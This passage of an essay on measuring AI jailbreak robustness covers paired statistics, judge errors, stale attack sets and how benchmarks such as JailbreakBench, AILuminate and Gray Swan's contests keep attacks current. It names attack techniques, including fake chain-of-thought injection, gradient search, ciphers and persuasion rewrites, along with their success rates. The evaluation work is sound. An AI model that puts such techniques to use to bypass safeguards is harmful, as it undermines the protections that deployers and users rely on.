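In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, Opus lost 25 of 315 battles and GPT-5.4 lost 30. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives a *p*-value of 0.573, so equally robust models would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. Comparing the models separately for each task and attacker lowers the *p*-value only to 0.447. If the true loss rates matched the observed ones, an unpaired test would need about 5,000 battles against each model to detect the difference with 80% power.

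The published results for each task can be used to estimate how much precision pairing adds. If the 21 tasks are treated as a sample of all the tasks that might have been in the test, the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 has a standard error of about 5.9 percentage points without pairing. Pairing by task reduces this to about 3.6, the same reduction as having 2.7 times as many tasks. Pairing helps because Opus and GPT-5.4 tended to fail on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.64 between their failure counts. The gain is about the same as in the replay example of A and B, but it doesn't require replaying anything.

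The correlation between Opus and Gemini was lower, at 0.29, and pairing reduced the standard error of their gap from about 6.1 points to 5.2. The gap was 8.9 points, which would be unlikely to arise by chance in the battles on these 21 tasks (*p* is about 0.001). But the 95% interval for other tasks of the same kind runs from about −2 to 20 points, so the two models might have scored about the same on a different set of tasks.

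The attacker may find a good trick early in one battle and never find one in the next. Pairing by goal can't remove this luck, but running more battles reduces its effect. For nine combinations of task and target, all with Opus as attacker, Jain and colleagues increased the number of battles from 5 to 60. The average width of the 95% intervals fell from 56.8 percentage points to 18.1, so even with 60 battles, the success rate on one task is uncertain by about nine points either way.

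Extra battles on the same task are like extra repeats of the same saved attack. They give a more precise rate for that task but no information about other tasks. An evaluator who wants a general ranking and has a fixed number of battles should usually spread them over more tasks.

### Comparing like with like

Narrow error bars don't help if the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

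Their main example of a failure on the first condition is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG, a gradient search, had 31%. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings and counted the best of the 392. For GCG, they counted a single reply to the final prompt. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which jailbreak is better.

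Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, also with about 50 tries each, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 88% on the same model. The two experiments used different judges, but the sophisticated jailbreak may have added very little to what repetition achieves alone.

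Replay makes it easy to give every target the same number of tries, but the evaluator still has to choose between scoring each try separately and counting an attack as successful if any try works. Suppose a fifth of the saved attacks always work on target X and the rest never do, while every attack works on target Y a fifth of the time. Both targets have a success rate of 20% per try. If each attack is sent ten times and any success counts, X stays at 20% and Y rises to 89%. Which rate is right depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying. Replaying the plain requests with the same number of tries would show how much of the success comes from the saved attacks.

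Small differences in set-up can also undermine a comparison. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and filtering of special characters. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system message. Two laboratories that replay the same attacks may therefore get different results for the same model.

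The second condition, valid measurement, can fail when requests in an attack set aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had counted as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Replaying such requests repeats the mistake on every target. If both targets answer them, the results are concordant and don't affect the gap, but if one target refuses harmless questions more often, it will look more robust.

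### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

A judge can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a successful attack, or it can count a failure as a success. If *a* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of successes it recognizes) × *a* + (share of failures it miscounts) × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it recognizes 76% of the successful attacks and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

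Replay doesn't prevent this, because systems still reply differently to the same attacks. About 200 attacks per system would detect this 14-point gap with 80% power, even though the gap comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. The study that reported this case also tested a jailbreak that succeeded more often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Claude Haiku when a simple rule judged the replies (40% against 24%), but less often when ChatGPT judged them (36% against 64%).

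Automatic judges may be much less accurate on attacked models than their developers report. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them harmless. On a balanced subset, other widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. This sample makes judges look worse than they would on all replies, because it leaves out the obvious refusals that the first judge recognized. But it is a realistic reason to doubt reported successes, especially for attacks that make thousands of attempts and count any reply the judge marks as harmful.

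Asking the same judge again helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged ten times whether an answer was correct. The ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged an answer once usually did so again.

A better method is to have people label a random sample of each target's replies and estimate the judge's two error rates separately for each target. The formula then gives the true rate. For the two systems in the example, it is (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 50% for both. With few human labels, the error rates are uncertain, so the corrected rates need wider error bars.

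In a paired replay, people can also focus their checking on the discordant pairs, since these produce the whole measured gap. With 340 attacks and the rates in the two-by-two table, there are about 37 such pairs. They should also check a random sample of the other pairs, because the judge may have missed a real disagreement by misscoring one of the replies. These checks require saved replies. Jain and colleagues didn't save the replies in their replay experiment, so nobody can now rescore it with a different judge.

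## How benchmark maintainers deal with attacks that go stale

Even a balanced set of attacks with an accurate judge becomes less useful over time. As developers release new models, the saved attacks stop working, and every new model scores close to zero. How the maintainer should respond depends partly on why the attacks stopped working.

### Why old attacks stop working

A developer may have trained its model on the published attacks. If the model learned only to recognise those texts, an attacker can reword them and succeed again. The model has really improved if it learned to resist the trick behind the attacks, though perhaps only against that trick.

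A defence may also block a whole format, such as requests written in a cipher. This stops attackers who rely on that format, but others can switch to a different one, and the defence may refuse harmless requests too. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) may have observed this kind of blocking in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They sent 264 hazardous requests to eight open models, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but it fell for three of the five larger models. Those three may recognise a jailbreak and refuse it whatever it asks for. Maple and colleagues also mention two other possible explanations, that the judge made errors and that the models couldn't interpret the disguised requests.

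Sometimes an attack stops working even though nobody has defended against it. A string found by gradient search may depend on quirks of one model, and a forged system message may imitate a format that the next model doesn't use. The new model is no more robust, and a fresh search would probably find another string that works.

Finally, the model may have become more robust in general. A score near zero is then correct, but the set has become too easy to distinguish a good model from a better one.

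An evaluator can separate these cases with a few extra tests. The table shows what to expect from each.

| Why the saved texts fail | Same trick, new wording | Other tricks | Harmless request in the old format |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the texts | works | work | gets an answer |
| A defence blocks the format | works only in another format | work | often gets a refusal |
| The wording doesn't suit the model | works after adjustment | work | gets an answer |
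| The model resists the trick | fails | work | gets an answer |
| The model is more robust in general | fails | often fail | gets an answer |

Only the last two rows are clear improvements, and replaying the old texts can't tell them from the first three.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered OpenAI's *Fake Chain-of-Thought* attack, which inserts text that imitates the model's own reasoning. OpenAI reports that the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had used attackers of this kind to train every main model since GPT-5.3, which probably caused the decline.

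GPT-5.6 probably learned more than to recognize specific attack texts. OpenAI found that it hadn't started refusing legitimate requests, which is evidence against a crude block on the format. It also resisted more than half the attacks in OpenAI's harder tests, including some on unfamiliar data. This puts the improvement somewhere between the last two rows of the table. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the figure of less than 10% comes from old texts or newly written ones, and only new ones would show that the technique no longer works.

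Human attackers also write fake reasoning that imitates the model's own. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the attempts in a public competition into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, three other strategies did slightly better. The paper suggests that the reasoning format may differ between models. A saved attack of this kind could therefore fail on a new model only because it imitates the wrong format.

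### A loss that old attacks might have missed

Models can also get worse, and a stale attack set may not reveal it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and, some months later, the point release Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

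The static attacks disguise each request with fixed methods, such as ciphers and role-play templates. In the persuasion attack, another model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without seeing any reply from the target. The tree search is adaptive because it tries several rewrites and uses the target's replies to choose the most promising rewrites to develop further.

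| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8 against all three attacks, but Fable 5.1 lost those gains on both attacks it was tested against. The loss did not extend to child-safety requests under tree search, where the attack success rate fell from 10.17% for Fable 5 to 5.49% for Fable 5.1.

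Most of the real loss was in persuasion. Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which can't be harmful. Among attempts that did get a reply, persuasion succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Tree search rose less, from 9.7% to 12.1%.

Franco didn't run the static disguises on Fable 5.1, so nobody knows whether they would have shown the loss. The disguises did show Opus 4.8 to be less robust than Fable 5, succeeding 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, but this took 46,956 attempts on each model. In a benchmark with 500 such attacks, the expected number of successes would be less than one for either model. Disguises also test something different from persuasion, so Fable 5.1 might have kept its near-perfect score on them while becoming much easier to persuade.

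A different fixed set would probably have revealed the loss. Because the persuasion attack doesn't depend on the target's replies, an evaluator could have saved the prompts written for Fable 5 and sent them to Fable 5.1. At the measured rates, about 1 of 200 randomly sampled prompts would succeed on Fable 5 and about 15 would succeed on Fable 5.1.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Franco used one attacking model for the first two targets and a newer one for Fable 5.1, so part of the difference in results may come from the attacker. Replaying saved prompts would also have avoided this problem by keeping the attacker the same.

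For this to work, the evaluator would have had to save the failed prompts too. Only 33 of the persuasion prompts succeeded against Fable 5. Replaying just those would show whether they still worked, but would miss the several hundred that had failed before and now succeeded.

### Keeping the attack program

Maintainers can keep a benchmark from going stale by saving the program that generates attacks, rather than the attacks themselves. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach in its public ranking of image classifiers. Its standard test, *AutoAttack*, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images for which the earlier ones failed. It computes new changes to the images for every classifier, so a developer can't prepare by training on a saved list.

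A developer can still build a defence that happens to defeat these four attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore accept results from stronger attacks, including ones designed to break a particular defence. The ranking has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

They also added an automatic warning. Three of the four attacks use the classifier's gradients, while the fourth uses only its outputs. If the fourth lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the others, something is probably interfering with the gradients, so the program flags the result as unreliable. One classifier's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting the fourth attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%.

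Scores in the AutoAttack column stay comparable over the years because every classifier faces the same program. The other column better estimates each classifier's real weakness but ranks classifiers less fairly, since more people have tried to break an old and famous classifier than one that came out last month.

AutoAttack has lasted unusually well. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes it as the ranking's standard tool. Croce and colleagues had promised to replace it if another automatic attack consistently did better with a similar amount of computation.

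This is partly because RobustBench restricts what AutoAttack has to attack. The ranking excludes classifiers that behave randomly, have no usable gradients, or run a search before each answer, because no standard attack handles these reliably. The threat model is also narrow. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that at the usual strength AutoAttack changes images so visibly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that other attacks do better against classifiers with such a detector. Language models accept any text, so their evaluators can't limit the attacker as neatly.

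Several benchmarks for language models also supply programs or environments. HarmBench, the source of many of the harmful requests in earlier sections, includes working attacks as well as requests, so an evaluator can rerun an attack on each new target, but the goals stay the same. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) lists HarmBench among the benchmarks whose fixed goals and non-adaptive attacks can give a false sense of security. Zou works at Gray Swan, which runs a competing kind of test, but the point about goals is fair, because a developer can train a model to refuse 240 known requests however an attacker phrases them.

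AgentDojo provides an environment with simulated tools, and users can add their own tasks, attacks and defences. Many people instead run the attack templates that come with it, although in re-tests by Nasr and colleagues, a template missed most of what an adaptive search found. The benchmark still goes stale if users don't add new attacks. If they do, two papers can report success rates on AgentDojo for entirely different attacks.

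*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds adaptation into the test. One model plans a multi-step attack on an agent, a second carries it out and revises it after reading the agent's replies, and a third judges whether it worked. The benchmark has 644 test cases in 28 environments. Jiang and colleagues call it "a live benchmark rather than a static dataset", meaning that people can easily add environments, attacks and defences.

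AgentLAB uses a model to generate new attack texts for every target, but that model will become outdated, and scores obtained with its replacement won't be comparable with the old ones.

### Publishing the prompts

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and publishes everything. It collects attack prompts for 100 harmful requests and stores each prompt with its target model, the model's reply and the number of queries it took to find the prompt. Anyone can submit new attacks or defences, and the ranking records the date of each test.

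The benchmark's open models, such as Vicuna and Llama 2, never change, so anyone with the weights can repeat an old test and get nearly the same result. But commercial models change, and after Chao and colleagues released their prompts, the success rate of one set against OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, a drop they attribute to safety patches. A popular role-play template from a public website failed on every request they tried against those models, probably for the same reason.

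Chao and colleagues would count some of this as success, because they published the prompts partly so that developers could train on them and make their models safer. But a prompt is a much less useful test of a model that has trained on it. If the published prompts fail on a new commercial model, outsiders can't tell whether its developer fixed a general weakness or just blocked these prompts.

The benchmark guards against one kind of false improvement by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Its maintainers flag any model or defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. This catches a model that refuses nearly everything, but not one that refuses only when it sees a familiar jailbreak format, because the harmless requests aren't put inside jailbreaks. An evaluator could test for this by putting them inside the saved jailbreaks and checking whether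 the model still answers.

### Hiding the prompts

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps most of its test material secret. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts that come from the same pool. Developers can get the practice set on request, and a tenth of it is public. The official set, which determines the grades, is confidential. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set while watching for signs that developers have tuned their models to the test.

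Two matched sets make such tuning easy to detect. If a system fails on 5% of the official prompts, its failure rate on the practice prompts would rarely differ by more than about 0.6 percentage points by chance, assuming the prompts are independent. A system that does better on the practice set by much more than that has probably trained on it.

Ghosh and colleagues also don't reveal which models do the judging or how MLCommons combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise use the same judge as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

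AILuminate's ordinary prompts are only mildly adversarial. Half are written as if by a naive user, and half as if by a user who knows a few simple excuses, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons therefore built a separate jailbreak benchmark, which Maple and colleagues ran on eight models. MLCommons keeps the attack texts, the code and the list of included attacks secret.

Hiding the test set prevents developers from training on the exact texts, but it can't keep the attacks new. MLCommons takes all its techniques from published research and other people's submissions, so a developer can collect the same techniques and train on all of them. A hidden set of known attacks is a good test of whether a model resists those techniques in new wording, which a public set can't show. It provides little evidence about resistance to techniques that nobody has published.

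Secrecy can also fail during the test. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the prompts to its developer's servers, where the developer may be able to read them. Maple and colleagues avoided this risk by testing only models with public weights, which an evaluator can run on its own machines.

The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the maintainer. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* published results without naming the systems. Version 1.0 names them and gives each an overall grade, but withholds each system's results for particular hazards and kinds of attack. Maple and colleagues reserve the prompts, replies and scores for authorised auditors. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

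An audit matters here because the judge makes mistakes. Maple and colleagues found that it tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, and that its error rate was still above their target. Only people whom MLCommons admits can read the replies and look for these mistakes, whereas anyone could do so with an open benchmark.

The b3 benchmark has the same problem with its 210 private attacks. A reasonable compromise is to publish each private set when the maintainers retire it. Outsiders could then check old scores, and developers couldn't use the texts to raise current scores. But publication would also give attackers any texts that still work.

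### Collecting new attacks every few months

Gray Swan, a company that organises public attack contests, takes a more expensive approach and pays people to write new attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. They had to plant an instruction that made an agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

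Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. So far Gray Swan has held rounds more often than that. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that took part in a related contest, rounds followed in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August.

They also built a replay set of 2,679 successful attacks from the first competition, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Each company gets only the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while government institutes in Britain and the United States get the full set. Other researchers can download the test environment and ask Gray Swan to run the full set for them.

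Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks publicly, all of which worked on Alibaba's open model Qwen3 VL. They chose attacks that had failed on every closed commercial model in the competition, which makes the set fairly safe to publish but nearly useless for comparing commercial models. A developer who reports a perfect score on it has shown almost nothing about their model's robustness.

The most informative attacks to release would also be the most dangerous. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus.

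People usually develop new attacks against the models current at the time. Because of source bias, a replay set can show robustness improving from one model generation to the next even when it hasn't.

Dziemian and colleagues' results show how large this effect might be. They replayed all 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition, and 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 369 of the attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios) could have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on that model again, about 36% of the remaining attacks must have worked on it too, compared with at most about 19% on Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks developed directly against Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore explain only part of the gap, and Gemini 3 Pro does seem to resist these attacks better. The comparison doesn't measure how Gemini 3 Pro would do against people who were trying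 to break it.

Later rounds can answer that, but their scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, because the changes that keep the competition current also affect the results. If a company's models fail on 8% of attempts in one round and 4% in the next, the newer models may be more robust, the scenarios may be harder for attackers, or the prize may have attracted different people.

### Linking old scores to new ones

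Exam boards have a similar problem, since students in different years sit different papers. One solution is an *overlap design*, in which some students take both papers. The board can use their results to measure how much harder one paper is than the other and adjust the scores.

A benchmark maintainer can do the same by running the old and new attack sets on several *anchor models*. Suppose the two sets give these success rates:

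| Anchor model | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 45% |
| C | 30% | 65% |

In this invented example, the rate on the new set is always twice the old rate plus five percentage points. If a recent model scores 35% on the new set, its equivalent on the old scale is (35 − 5) / 2 = 15%. Real results won't fit a line this neatly, so the maintainer needs enough anchors to see how far they deviate from it.

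The link can also reveal staleness. Suppose the maintainer also runs the old set on the recent model, and the attacks succeed 2% of the time instead of the 15% predicted from the model's results on the new set. One obvious possible explanation is that the model was trained on the old attacks. Another is source bias, if people developed the new attacks against this model and not against the anchors.

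The anchor models must stay available and unchanged, which favours open models over commercial ones. Neither attack set should contain attacks developed against the anchors, or at least both should contain a similar share. The anchors must also be neither too weak nor too strong. Attacks strong enough to challenge Fable 5 might all work on a small model from 2023, and a 100% success rate on the new set can't be used to work out how the two scales relate.

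Exam boards can also repeat a few old questions in each new paper. Repeating attacks is riskier because they get easier to resist once developers have trained on them. The maintainer may then conclude that models have improved when only the repeated attacks have gone stale. An open model's saved weights don't change, so open models make better anchors than attacks. A maintainer that does repeat attacks should keep them hidden.

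Several maintainers already have parts of such a design. Chao and colleagues ask people who submit a new attack to JailbreakBench to include prompts for Vicuna and Llama 2, so that others can compare it directly with earlier attacks on the same two models. Both models are now far weaker than current systems. Dziemian and colleagues ran old attacks on two models from outside the competition. To link old attacks to new ones, Gray Swan would also need to enter some of the original 13 models in later rounds.

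MLCommons uses a simpler method in AILuminate, where a system's grade can depend on its rate of unsafe replies divided by that of a reference system. If new prompts are harder, both rates go up and the ratio changes less than either rate. This amounts to an overlap design with a single anchor, and it works only if harder prompts raise every system's rate by about the same factor. MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark also sends each request without an attack, which gives later versions a baseline that doesn't depend on the attacks.

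Overlap is just as useful when the evaluator replaces an attacking program. In the tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the attacker changed while the requests and judges stayed the same. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much of the apparent loss came from the change of attacker. Franco points this out but hasn't done the rerun.
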